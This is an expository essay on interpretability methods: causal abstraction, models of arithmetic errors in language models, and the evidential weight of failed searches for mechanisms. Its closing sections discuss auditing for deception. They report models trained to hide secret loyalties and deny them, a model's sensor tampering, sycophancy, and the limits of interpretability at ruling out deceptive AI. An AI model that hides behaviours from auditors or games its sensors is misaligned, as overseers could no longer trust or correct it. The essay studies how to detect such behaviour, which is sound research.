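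Even a correct condition leaves open where the network goes wrong. In an early-fault model, the carry variable itself is wrong: it is 1 only when the units digits add up to 12 or more. In a late-fault model, the carry variable is right, but the final step ignores it when the units digits of the problem add up to 10 or 11. Both models give the same answer as the network to every ordinary problem. They differ when we copy the carry from a source problem into a base problem:

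| Base | Source of the carry | Idealised algorithm | Early-fault model | Late-fault model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | No swap | 91 | 81 | 81 |
| 27 + 64 | 25 + 38 | 91 | 91 | 81 |
| 25 + 38 | 27 + 64 | 63 | 53 | 63 |
| 21 + 34 | 27 + 64 | 65 | 55 | 65 |

In the second row, the early-fault model predicts that a carry from 25 + 38 corrects the answer, while the late-fault model predicts that the answer stays wrong because the final step still does not use the carry.

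Over random pairs with the right alignment map, the three hypotheses would score as follows:

| Hypothesis | IIA if the network has the early fault | IIA if the network has the late fault |
|---|---|---|
| Idealised algorithm | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Early-fault model | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| Late-fault model | 0.81 | 1.00 |

If the network has the late fault, the idealised algorithm fails only when the base meets the condition and the source has a carry, which happens in about 8% of pairs. The early-fault model fails in 19% of pairs, even though it predicts every ordinary answer and the idealised algorithm does not. A model that matches all of a network's wrong answers can therefore have a lower IIA than the idealised algorithm if it puts the fault in the wrong place.

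### Different algorithms for different inputs

If a network handles some inputs differently from others, a high-level model of it must do the same. Pîslar and colleagues define a combined causal model, which divides the inputs into groups and assigns each group its own algorithm. The algorithms all have the same inputs and outputs. On any input, only the intermediate variables of its group's algorithm are active, and all other intermediate variables have an empty value.

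A combined model for summing three numbers might start by adding the first two if the first number is at most 3, start by adding the last two if it is 4 to 6, and otherwise add all three at once. For 2 + 5 + 9 it would compute 7 and then 16, and for 5 + 5 + 9 it would compute 14 and then 19.

The trivial algorithm adds all three numbers at once and specifies no intermediate steps. Pîslar and colleagues define the strength of a combined model as the share of inputs it assigns to non-trivial algorithms, and they measure its faithfulness by IIA. A combined model that leaves every input to the trivial algorithm is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Assigning every input to one detailed algorithm maximizes strength but usually lowers IIA.

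To find a good compromise, they choose a minimum IIA and assign inputs greedily:

1. For each algorithm, try swaps between every two inputs in both directions. A pair scores 1 if both swaps give the predicted answer, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does.
2. For each algorithm, rank the unassigned inputs by how well their swaps work. Add them to a group in that order for as long as the average score within the group stays above the minimum.
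3. Assign the largest group to its algorithm, remove those inputs and repeat.
4. Leave the remaining inputs to the trivial algorithm.

The procedure never reconsiders an assignment, so it may miss a better division.

The test used a GPT-2 small model trained to evaluate logical expressions with two true-or-false variables, X and Y. An "and" or an "or" joins the two, and a "not" may stand before X, before Y and before the whole expression. Together with the values of X and Y, this gives 64 possible inputs. A model could solve the task by working from the inside out, or by using De Morgan's laws to move the outer "not" inwards, so that "not (not X and Y)" becomes "X or not Y".

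At layer 10, no single algorithm tested covered more than about half of the inputs with an IIA of 1. One combination, which stored X for some inputs and X after applying its own "not" for others, covered 75%. Another covered 88%. For some inputs it stored whether a "not" stands before X, and for others it stored X after applying both its own "not" and the outer one, as De Morgan's laws require. At a minimum IIA of 0.8, the single algorithms covered every input, so combining them added nothing. In the addition task, combinations at layer 7 likewise helped only when the required IIA was 0.9 or higher.

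These percentages need some caution because the procedure chose the groups using swaps among all 64 inputs, which left no inputs to test the result on. The scores also count only swaps between inputs in the same group. Although the definition allows a condition such as "the first number is at most 3", the greedy procedure returns a list of inputs, so someone still has to find the rule behind the list.

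### Turning failed swaps into new variables

Li and colleagues add a step to look for such a rule. They find large groups of inputs in which swaps succeed in both directions for at least 98% of pairs, then train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to. If the classifier succeeds, the groups probably reflect a real difference between inputs, and the features it relies on may reveal that difference.

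Their network that computes "(A and B) or C" shows how this can improve a hypothesis. The network reads six tokens. A is true if the third and fifth tokens differ, B if the first and sixth differ, and C if the second and fourth match. The researchers began at the early site where the final answer had scored 0.78.

Sorting the inputs at this site gave two groups, one where "A and B" was always false and one where it was always true. This suggested treating "A and B" as a variable of its own. A search for this variable found a nearly perfect match at a later token and a partial match at layer 5. Sorting the inputs again at the site of the partial match gave new groups, and A was always false in one of them. This suggested splitting "A and B" into separate variables, A and B.

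The groups alone do not prove that the network contains these variables. When "A and B" is true, the final answer is always true, so the algorithm predicts no change for any swap within that group, and a part of the network that does nothing would pass the test. Separate searches give better support, locating C at the site that scored 0.78 and A at the layer 5 site. The result also favours "(A and B) or C" over "(A or C) and (B or C)", although the two formulas always give the same answer.

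In the test on Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, the position hypothesis worked for the first three of the ten groups and the last one. A classifier that used only the position selected inputs with an IIA of 0.90, and another that used features from a sparse autoencoder selected inputs with an IIA of 0.98. A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks an internal state into many features, only a few of which are active at once.

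The third test is less convincing. Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1 8B for a subspace that stores the language spoken in a city and got an IIA of only 14.3%. Sorting produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But a swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so an intervention with no effect would pass within each group and fail between them. High scores within these groups are therefore weak evidence that the subspace stores language.

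Both papers address incomplete explanations of right answers, since Pîslar and colleagues' networks made no errors and Li and colleagues discarded theirs. But the definition of a combined model doesn't require its algorithms to be correct. For the network that drops carries, a combined model could put the problems whose units digits add up to 10 or 11 in one group and assign that group an algorithm that adds without carrying.

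### Explanations of wrong answers

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch et al., 2024) explains arithmetic in Llama-3 8B and three other language models as the combined effect of many simple rules, a "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron is active because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Together, these small contributions make 158 the highest-scoring answer.

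About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of Llama's performance. Nikankin and colleagues could assign 91% of these neurons to a recognisable type of heuristic. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, on problems to which the heuristic applies. Accuracy fell less on other problems.

They then compared 50 problems that Llama answered correctly with 50 that it answered wrongly. On average, more heuristics applied to the problems it got wrong, which is evidence against one possible explanation for the errors, that too few heuristics applied. The data were consistent with the other explanation, that the heuristics gave the right answer too little total support, though the difference was slight.

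This gives one reason Llama sometimes answers incorrectly, but it doesn't predict which wrong answer Llama will give. An error model would have to add up the neurons' contributions to every candidate answer and predict the one with the highest total. It might also need different neurons, because Nikankin and colleagues used only correctly answered problems to find the relevant parts of the network, and so could have missed components that matter only when Llama is wrong.

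Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, come closer to an error model. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B write a sum one digit at a time from the left, so they must choose the hundreds digit before they write the tens and units. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models look only one digit ahead. If the tens digits add up to 8 or less, there is no carry into the hundreds, and if they add up to 10 or more, there is. If they add up to exactly 9, the carry depends on the units, and the proposed rule guesses at random whether there is one. For 147 + 255 = 402, the tens digits add up to 9, so the rule gives 3 or 4 as the first digit.

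The researchers tested the rule on five sets of 100 problems. The models did well on the three sets in which the tens digits alone determine whether to carry into the hundreds, and had trouble with the two in which the tens digits add up to 9. One of the difficult sets contained only problems without a carry, such as 256 + 142, so a general weakness at carrying cannot explain the errors. The rule also predicted how accuracy falls as more numbers are added together, although the models did somewhat worse than predicted with 8 to 11 numbers. Llama-3 8B, which writes three digits at a time, had the same difficulty with six-digit sums when a carry into the first three digits had to come from two digits further right.

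Their prediction for overall accuracy is less reliable. The tens digits can have 19 different sums, and only one of these leaves the carry open, so Baeumel and colleagues calculate

$$\frac{18\times1+1\times0.5}{19}=0.974$$

Without an example in the prompt, the measured accuracy was 97.1% for Gemma and 94.6% for Mistral. With an example, it was 98.0% and 97.5%. The 19 sums are not equally common. Ten of the 100 pairs of digits add up to 9, so the rule predicts an accuracy of about 95% for random digits. Three of the four measurements are higher, which suggests that the models are right more than half the time in the unclear cases.

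The lookahead rule uses stated variables and extends to new kinds of problem. But the main tests measure how often a digit is right, not whether a wrong digit is the one the rule predicts. The evidence from inside the models comes from probes, which could hardly read the units digit while Mistral and Gemma were generating the hundreds digit. A stronger test would swap the lookahead variable from a source problem into a base problem. If the base is 147 + 255 and the source is 147 + 293, whose tens digits add up to 13, the swap should make the first digit 4 every time. The rule also may not apply to models such as GPT-J that write a short sum as a single token.

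A network can also give a wrong answer even though it contains a mechanism that would give the right one. *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) examines why language models fail to close parentheses correctly in code. The researchers found attention heads and neurons that each promote an answer independently, some reliably and some not. Errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. A steering method called RASteer raised some models' accuracy from 0% to around 100%. In such a model, a search for the idealised algorithm could fail because swapping the contents of the reliable components does not change the answer.

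Probes give some evidence of the same kind for addition. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, could read both the model's own answer and the correct answer from its internal states, even when the two differed. They could also predict with over 90% accuracy whether the model would be right. These results would fit a late fault, in which the network computes the right result but doesn't use it. However, a probe might compute the correct sum itself from the two numbers being added, as encoded in the internal states, and predicting an error does not explain why it occurs.

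Repairing an answer does not necessarily explain why it failed either. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), researchers copied internal states from working runs into failing ones and restored the missing behaviour in 19 of 30 cases in one comparison. The paper notes that this shows what the intervention can do, not how the failure naturally arises. It concludes only that the tested interventions did not reveal a local mechanism sufficient to explain the failure.

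### Errors that look random

The coin toss in the lookahead rule stands for whatever else influences the answer, which a more detailed error model might predict. It does not describe a random process inside the language model. Language models can choose each token at random according to their probabilities, but Baeumel and colleagues used a setting that makes them nearly always choose the most probable one.

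Randomness makes it hard to score an error model by counting matching answers. Suppose the lookahead rule is exactly right, including the coin toss. In the 10% of problems where the tens digits add up to 9, the rule's coin toss agrees with the network's half the time, so the rule matches 95% of the network's first digits. The idealised algorithm also matches 95%, because the network is right in half of those problems. Comparing probabilities separates the two, because the rule gives each of the two possible digits a probability of 50%, as the network does, while the idealised algorithm gives the wrong digit a probability of zero.

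Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compare probabilities in this way after swaps. They gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct lists of 20 statements like "Ann loves ale" and asked about one of them. Their combined model gives the answer from statement $i$ the score

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal N\big(i \mid i_P,\sigma(i_P)^2\big)+w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_L\}+w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf 1\{i=i_R\}$$

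The first term gives the most support to statements near position $i_P$ and falls off as a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the position. The second term adds support for the statement that contains the word in the question, at $i_L$. The third term uses a pointer to the answer word itself, at $i_R$. The weights $w$ set the strength of each mechanism. The researchers chose inputs for which the three mechanisms predict different answers after a swap.

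The researchers measured the similarity between predicted and actual probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1. A model with only an exact position scored 0.44 on average, worse than the 0.50 for giving all 20 answers the same probability. The combined model scored 0.95. Its bell curve is wide when the position lies in the middle of the list, which explains why Gemma often picks an answer from a nearby statement. The combined model thus uses a stated variable to predict answers that seem random. But these answers come from swaps, and the researchers averaged 150 swaps for each combination of positions, so the score does not measure how well the model predicts Gemma's mistakes on individual, unaltered inputs.

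At the other extreme, a model can predict how often a network errs without predicting any particular answer. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, assume that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long task and cause an error when they cross a threshold. This gives a formula for accuracy with two adjustable numbers, a noise rate $r$ and the number $q$ of directions in which errors can occur. For $q=2$ it reduces to

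$$\text{accuracy}=1-e^{-1/(rc^2)}$$

where $c$ is the length of the task. With $r = 0.001$, accuracy is nearly 100% at length 10, 67% at length 30 and 10% at length 100.

The formula fitted most of the results from about 200,000 prompts, which covered eight tasks and three models. It failed completely when Gemini 2.5 Pro did ordinary addition, but worked when the prompt prescribed a method. Raju and Netrapalli suggest that the model used different methods for numbers of different lengths. The formula can therefore help to detect a change of algorithm. However, two networks with the same accuracy at every length could make entirely different mistakes.

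### Rules that fit the errors by accident

An error model has to predict errors that were not used to choose it, because a researcher with enough candidate conditions can explain almost any small set of errors. Suppose a network drops the carry in five of ten problems. A condition that is true or false at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being true of exactly those five. A researcher who tries 1,000 independent conditions like this has a 62% chance of finding at least one match. On ten new problems, that condition would again have only a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all of them right.

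Brown and VanLehn saw this danger in the work of other researchers, who had modelled many bugs by changing rules in a correct subtraction procedure. They objected that this success was "just a tribute to the expressive power" and modularity of the language used to write the rules. They wanted a theory that generates the known bugs but not "star-bugs", procedures so absurd that experts agree no child would follow them. In their theory, a child who has forgotten or never learned part of a procedure gets stuck and improvises a repair. The theory limits which parts can be missing and which repairs are allowed, and these limits determine which bugs are possible.

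The same concern applies to combined models, because each added algorithm gives the greedy procedure another chance to find a group that fits. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used 70% of their 8,000 combinations of positions to fit the weights and kept the rest for validation and testing. Their model has only 44 adjustable numbers, too few to store the results. Raju and Netrapalli mention further parameters that would improve their fit but warn against overfitting.

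A search inside the network adds a second source of flexibility, the alignment map. Training could produce a map that makes a false error model look correct, just as it can for a false idealised algorithm. To guard against this, the researcher can choose the rule using the network's ordinary answers before training the map, then test swaps on errors not used in either step. As a control, the researcher can reassign the wrong answers to other problems at random and repeat the whole search. The score on these shuffled errors shows how much agreement the method can produce when there is no rule to find.

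An error model is harder to establish for Alpaca's price task than for addition. A network that adds can give many wrong answers, so predicting its exact answer, such as 81 for 27 + 64, is a demanding test of an error model. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so any condition that identifies the questions Alpaca gets wrong also predicts its answers to them. The probabilities Alpaca assigns to yes and no would allow a finer test, such as whether errors become more likely as the price approaches a bound.

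## How much a failed search should count as evidence

A failed search can make it more likely that a mechanism is absent, but it can't prove it. How much more likely depends mainly on the detection rate, the probability that the search finds the mechanism when it is there. Few of the searches described so far had a measured detection rate.

### Bayes' rule for a search that found nothing

If finding something would make a hypothesis more probable, then looking for it and not finding it must make the hypothesis less probable, though the effect may be tiny. In a 2009 paper on the slogan "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence", the philosopher Elliott Sober separated whether an observation is evidence at all from how strong that evidence is. For example, a fossil halfway in form between two living species is good evidence that they share an ancestor. But very few animals leave fossils,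 so we would probably fail to find one even if the ancestor existed, and the failure is only weak evidence against it.

Some failed searches are no evidence that a variable is absent, because the method would have missed it even if it were there. Catching no small fish in a wide-meshed net doesn't show whether the lake contains any. Similarly, a linear search can't be expected to find a variable that no linear subspace isolates, even if the network represents it.

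Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the search, that the network contains the mechanism $M$. Let $d$ be the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate, which is the probability that the search reports the mechanism when it is absent. After a failed search,

$$P(M\mid\text{not found})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

Suppose a search with a false-positive rate of 5% is run on 200 networks, half of which contain the mechanism. If its detection rate is 90%, it misses the mechanism in 10 of the 100 networks that have it and correctly finds nothing in 95 of the other 100. So 10 of the 105 failed searches, or about 10%, are misses. If the detection rate is 30%, 70 of the 165 failed searches are misses, or about 42%.

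| Detection rate | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 10% | 49% |
| 60% | 4.5% | 30% | 79% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 42% | 87% |
| 5% | 10% | 50% | 90% |

In the last row, the search reports the mechanism equally often whether or not it is there, so a failed search doesn't change the probability that the mechanism is present. The false-positive rate affects the weight of a failed search less than the detection rate does. With a detection rate of 90% and a starting probability of 50%, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 50% raises the final probability only from 10% to 17%.

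A high detection rate is hard to achieve because a search can fail at many points. Suppose that, in a network that contains the mechanism, each of the six premises for "not found, therefore absent" has a 90% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are. The search then finds the mechanism in only 53% of such networks, and a failed search lowers the probability that the mechanism is present from a starting value of 50% to 33%.

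Repeating a search may not help much. Three independent failures, each with a detection rate of 30%, would lower the probability that the mechanism exists from 50% to 29%. But if the search misses the mechanism because the encoding is nonlinear, all three attempts will miss it for the same reason, and the probability will stay near 42%, the value after one failure.

### Planting a mechanism and looking for it

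A recent search for a carry illustrates the problem of an unknown detection rate. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) used Boundless DAS on two checkpoints of a language model, at four layers and two token positions. Every swap should have changed one digit of the answer to a four-digit arithmetic problem, so an intervention with no effect would have scored zero. The selected interventions gave the predicted answer for one of 64 held-out pairs in one checkpoint and eight of 64 in the other.

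These scores are very low, but we can't use them in Bayes' rule without knowing how often the same search finds a carry in a network that has one. The search had to learn a rotation of a 4,096-dimensional state from only 1,024 pairs, while Sutter and colleagues trained their carry search in Llama on 34,400. It may therefore have missed a carry that one trained on more pairs would have found.

Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting the mechanism in a set of networks, running the same search on each and counting the successes. Running the search on similar networks without the mechanism gives the false-positive rate. They can plant a mechanism by training a network until swapping its activations between inputs gives the results expected from a chosen algorithm. They can also use Tracr, which compiles a short program into transformer weights.

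Testing a search on only a few planted networks leaves its detection rate uncertain. If the search succeeds in 18 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. A failed search would lower a starting probability of 50% to 10% if the detection rate were 90%, but only to 25% if it were 68%.

For one part of the MIB benchmark, Mueller and colleagues trained a model to solve indirect object identification, the task with Mary and John, through a circuit they had chosen in advance. They then tested whether circuit-finding methods scored the connections in this circuit higher than the rest. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the circuit outranks a randomly chosen one from outside it. The best method scored 0.81, and random rankings averaged 0.44.

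The method that swaps each connection separately and measures its exact effect scored only 0.28, so it tended to rank the true circuit below irrelevant connections. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. The method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, and the effect of disabling one connection may not predict the effect of disabling several together. Testing on a planted circuit revealed the weakness of a method that researchers might easily have trusted because it measures effects directly.

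Converting an AUROC of 0.81 into a detection rate would require a cut-off for deciding which connections count as found. The benchmark also has no planted variables for DAS, but it offers a weaker check because DAS worked for other variables in the same models. In Llama-3.1 8B, DAS reached 91% at its best layer for the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question and 65% for the carry. In Gemma-2 2B, the carry scores were no better than chance. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether the models have a carry variable.

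### Testing whether a measure rejects wrong explanations

Another kind of test with known answers measures how well researchers can recognise a wrong explanation. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) assembled ten systems with well-established high-level explanations. The systems included a gas, a logic circuit, a microprocessor and a transformer compiled with Tracr. They linked each explanation to its system by hand, then made invalid versions by altering the system, the explanation or the link between them. They used these versions to test whether more than 30 measures of validity could distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones.

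In six further tests with deliberately subtle faults, IIA detected only two. It compares final outputs, so it can miss a fault in an intermediate variable, and it doesn't disturb the parts of the system that the explanation treats as irrelevant. The researchers' own measure, causal abstraction error, checks intermediate variables and disturbs those parts, and it detected all six faults.

Most faults showed up within 30 interventions, but rare ones took longer. In one test, transformers ranked the tokens in a sequence by size, and the wrong explanation failed only when the first token was the smallest. In a sequence of 15 tokens, this happens one time in 15. The number of interventions needed to detect the fault grew in proportion to its rarity. By the same reasoning, if a fault affects one input in 1,000, it takes about 3,000 random tests to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

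This experiment is mainly about false positives, because Méloux and colleagues supplied each explanation instead of searching for it. On detection, they cite a 2017 study in which Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor. Jonas and Kording could observe every part of it but failed to recover its high-level organisation. Engineers had designed that organisation, so the failure was evidence against the methods.

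### Eliminating hypotheses from a complete list

If researchers can list every mechanism that a network might use, they can eliminate the wrong ones and don't need a detection rate. Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, propose a procedure for doing this:

1. Start with all the candidate algorithms that fit the network's ordinary behaviour.
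2. Find an intervention for which at least two candidates predict different results.
3. Run it on the network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong result.
4. Repeat until no intervention below a chosen cost separates the remaining candidates.

If the true algorithm was on the list, every remaining candidate provably predicts the correct result of every permitted intervention below that limit. The researchers can then issue a certificate even if they don't know which remaining candidate is true.

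Each test network received three handwritten digits. The first digit determined which of the other two to use, and the network's task was to detect whether that digit was at least 5. In the images available to the auditor, high digits were reddish and low ones greenish, so a network could succeed by using either shape or colour. Khanzadeh and colleagues audited 18 networks on ten images each. They had trained nine normally and planted a mixture of shape and colour in six. The other three had a bypass, described below.

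For the first two groups, the true algorithm was on the list for 96% of the images, and all 1,728 runs on those images ended with a correct certificate. At one cost limit, the audits needed an average of 13.6 changes per image. On the remaining images, 12% of the certificates were wrong.

An incomplete list of candidates can produce a false certificate, as it did for the three bypass networks. In every candidate, the network's recorded reading of the first digit controlled the selection. These networks used a separate pathway, so changing the recorded reading had no effect. The procedure tests only points on which the candidates differ, so it did not test this one. When the researchers allowed interventions inside the network and set a higher resource limit, 97% of runs ended with a false certificate. Twenty additional random interventions exposed 69% of these.

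Researchers can therefore rule out a particular algorithm by elimination only if they already know how its variables would correspond to parts of the network. Each network in this study had one unit per digit to provide this correspondence. In a language model, researchers would first have to find the site and the alignment map, and failing to find them would not rule out the algorithm.

### What a statistical guarantee covers

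Even a score for one known map is only an estimate from a limited number of swaps. Researchers also tend to watch the results as they arrive and stop when the score looks good, which makes ordinary confidence intervals unreliable. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher checks. The researcher has to state in advance which inputs and interventions the claim covers, and the guarantee applies only to the average score over those.

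When the number of tests $n$ is fixed beforehand, a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality is enough. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|\hat\theta-\theta|\le\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $\hat\theta$ is the measured average and $\theta$ the true one. Wu and colleagues scored their Alpaca rotations on 1,000 examples, which gives a margin of 0.043 at 95% confidence. If a researcher picks the best of 100 rotations, a simple correction widens the margin to 0.064. So chance can't explain why the midpoint rotation scored 0.70 and the "left boundary" rotation 0.90. But the margin doesn't cover rotations that training missed.

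The guarantee also depends heavily on the chosen interventions. Asiaee simplified a network that recognises handwritten digits by keeping 256 of the 512 units in one layer. When each of these units had a 10% chance of being swapped, the best simplified network agreed with the original 99.0% of the time, and Asiaee could certify agreement of at least 90% after 64 runs. With a 50% chance, the same simplified network agreed only 68.9% of the time.

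A high certified score doesn't show which heads belong to the mechanism. On the task with Mary and John, restoring three attention heads in GPT-2 small recovered 96.4% of the model's normal behaviour, and restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2%. Both circuits were certified as passing a 90% threshold within 110 runs. Asiaee describes this as the difference between estimating a quantity and identifying the causal structure.

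In the same experiment, a cruder version of the method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, could not certify the three-head circuit at 90% in 2,000 runs. Only the sensitivity of the statistical test had changed, so the failure to certify the circuit doesn't show that its true score is low. To show that, a researcher needs an upper bound on the score that is below the threshold.

### From planted mechanisms to learned ones

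Planted mechanisms are often tidier than the ones networks learn for themselves. Sutter and colleagues trained theirs to occupy whole neurons, and Khanzadeh and colleagues note that more spread-out representations would first require a learned alignment. A search's detection rate on such networks is probably higher than its rate on a language model.

The difference can also go the other way. Measuring each connection exactly did worse than random on MIB's planted circuit, but it was the best method on the same task in GPT-2 small. The two results use different measures. The true circuit in GPT-2 isn't known with certainty, so Mueller and colleagues could score only how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour. Still, the results are a reason not to assume that a method that succeeds on one network will succeed on another.

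*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) counts cases in which the circuit that scored better on a standard measure behaved worse on new data. In networks from InterpBench, whose circuits are known, the gap was at least five percentage points in only 2 of 1,310 such cases. In the paper's other set of circuits, under the same kind of intervention, the gap was that large in 36 of 959. Serious errors of this kind may therefore be harder to notice in networks with planted circuits.

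How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how often a search finds it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and not to admit it when asked. They then had an AI agent investigate each model with a set of auditing tools. The agent's success varied greatly with the training method, and it found behaviours more easily in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour. A single detection rate averaged over all 56 models would hide this difference.

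Researchers can make the comparison fairer by planting a mechanism in several ways, including some that their search handles badly, and reporting a separate rate for each. They can also use learned mechanisms as controls, as Csordás and colleagues did with their retrained recurrent networks. But researchers can't plant an algorithm that nobody has thought of, so no control can cover it.

### Mechanisms that may be impossible to tell apart

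Measuring a detection rate assumes that some efficient test can detect the mechanism. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, has considered whether this assumption might be false in principle. ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* discusses whether, when two very different mechanisms can produce the same output, an efficient method can always determine which one produced it on a given input.

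The closest example is the Fermat test in number theory, which checks whether a number $n$ is prime by picking a smaller number $a$ and testing whether $a^n$ leaves the remainder $a$ when divided by $n$. Every prime passes. Most other numbers fail for many choices of $a$, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for all of them. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a factor, all divide 560. Primes pass for a different reason, but repeating the Fermat test will never distinguish a Carmichael number from a prime.

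Better tests can catch Carmichael numbers such as 561, which the Fermat test can miss. The Rabin–Miller test, for example, can show that 561 is not prime by finding that 67² leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 561. If 561 were prime, 1 and 560 would be the only positive numbers below it whose squares leave that remainder. But people knew the Fermat test for many years before they found an efficient test that also catches Carmichael numbers, and ARC sees no obvious way to derive the better tests automatically from the weaker one.

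ARC is concerned about an AI system that plans by predicting what its sensors will show. The system might predict smiling faces because people will be happy or because someone will have tampered with the cameras. If no efficient method can tell these cases apart, even by studying the network's internal states, then the detection rate would be close to zero for every practical search, including searches that work well on planted mechanisms.

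ARC had not found a clear example of two distinct mechanisms that no known efficient method can separate. The post treats this failed search as weak evidence that an efficient method always exists, because that claim covers every possible circuit and because nobody has defined "distinct mechanisms" precisely enough to make counterexamples easy to recognise. It puts the chance at roughly 20% that some formal version of the claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. This concern is about the worst case, so it gives little reason to doubt that researchers could find a midpoint or a carry.

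### "We looked for a harmful mechanism and found none"

In safety work, the target of a search is usually much less specific than a carry. "A mechanism for deceiving users" could refer to many different algorithms, and a detection rate for all of them has to include the kinds that nobody planted. Suppose a search finds 90% of the mechanisms of familiar kinds and none of the unfamiliar ones, and both groups are equally likely. Its overall detection rate is 45%, so its failure lowers a starting probability of 50% to 37%. If it found 90% of all mechanisms, its failure would lower that probability to 10%.

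The starting probability matters too. If researchers already thought the model had only a 10% chance of containing such a mechanism, a failed search with a 30% detection rate lowers that to 7.6%. Nearly all of the reassurance in that low figure comes from what they believed before the search.

Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, doubts that such searches can ever be highly reliable. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he gives the difficulty of proving a negative as one reason: "How do you know you didn't just miss it?" He also asks whether researchers would need to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. One commenter on the post estimated that existing explanations accounted for only about 20% to 50% of even the small parts of a model they addressed.

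Nanda is equally doubtful about behavioural tests, and thinks that high reliability for systems far more intelligent than people would take a breakthrough, perhaps by AI researchers. He still wants interpretability used alongside other methods, because it may catch problems that they miss. The calculation above supports combining methods. If a behavioural test and an internal search each have a detection rate of 60% and their errors are independent, two failures lower a 50% starting probability to 15%, while one failure lowers it to 30%. The advantage of using both shrinks if they tend to miss the same mechanisms.

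Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, is more hopeful. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he compared the goal of interpretability to a brain scan that would be very likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including deception. He expected the field to reach this point within five to ten years, and wanted Anthropic to be able to reliably detect most model problems by 2027. He also acknowledged how incomplete existing methods were. Researchers had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

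In one experiment, a team at Anthropic deliberately introduced a flaw into a model, and several other teams had to work out what was wrong. Multiple teams succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. This is the right kind of experiment, but the teams knew there was something to find. An auditor of a new model doesn't know that and may stop looking sooner. One flaw also can't establish a detection rate for other flaws, and without unmodified models, the exercise can't establish a false-positive rate.

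Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who helped develop DAS, is also optimistic about the long run. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Potts (2025) points out that neural networks are deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. But he could not name a clear case in which interpretability had made a model safer. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely flattering towards its users, for example, people noticed the problem from its behaviour. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, he would rely mainly on extensive adversarial behavioural testing in the near term, and invest in interpretability for when those tests stop working.

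*AuditBench* partly supports this choice, since its most effective tools used other AI models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. But behavioural tests can also produce misleading null results. Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on up to 60,000 of their coloured images. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers altered one digit in each image, the networks gave the wrong answer, judged by the digits' shapes, 26% of the time. More tests on unaltered images would not have revealed that the networks had learned to read colour.

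Some researchers already word null results with these limits in mind. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of claims about how language models explain themselves, reports that an intervention left the text unchanged in 1,126 of 1,164 cases in one model and 2,975 of 2,988 in another. A single, deliberately large edit had confirmed that the text could change, but the intervention was usually too weak to change which token the model ranked first, so a smaller effect inside the model would not have appeared in the text. The paper therefore calls these null results "not an equivalence result", meaning that they don't show the true effect to be negligible.

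A safety report can be equally specific by giving the search's detection rate along with its result, as in "The search found 18 of 20 planted mechanisms for deception, and found no such mechanism in the released model." Readers can then calculate how much the failure should count, and decide whether the planted mechanisms resemble the ones they are worried about.
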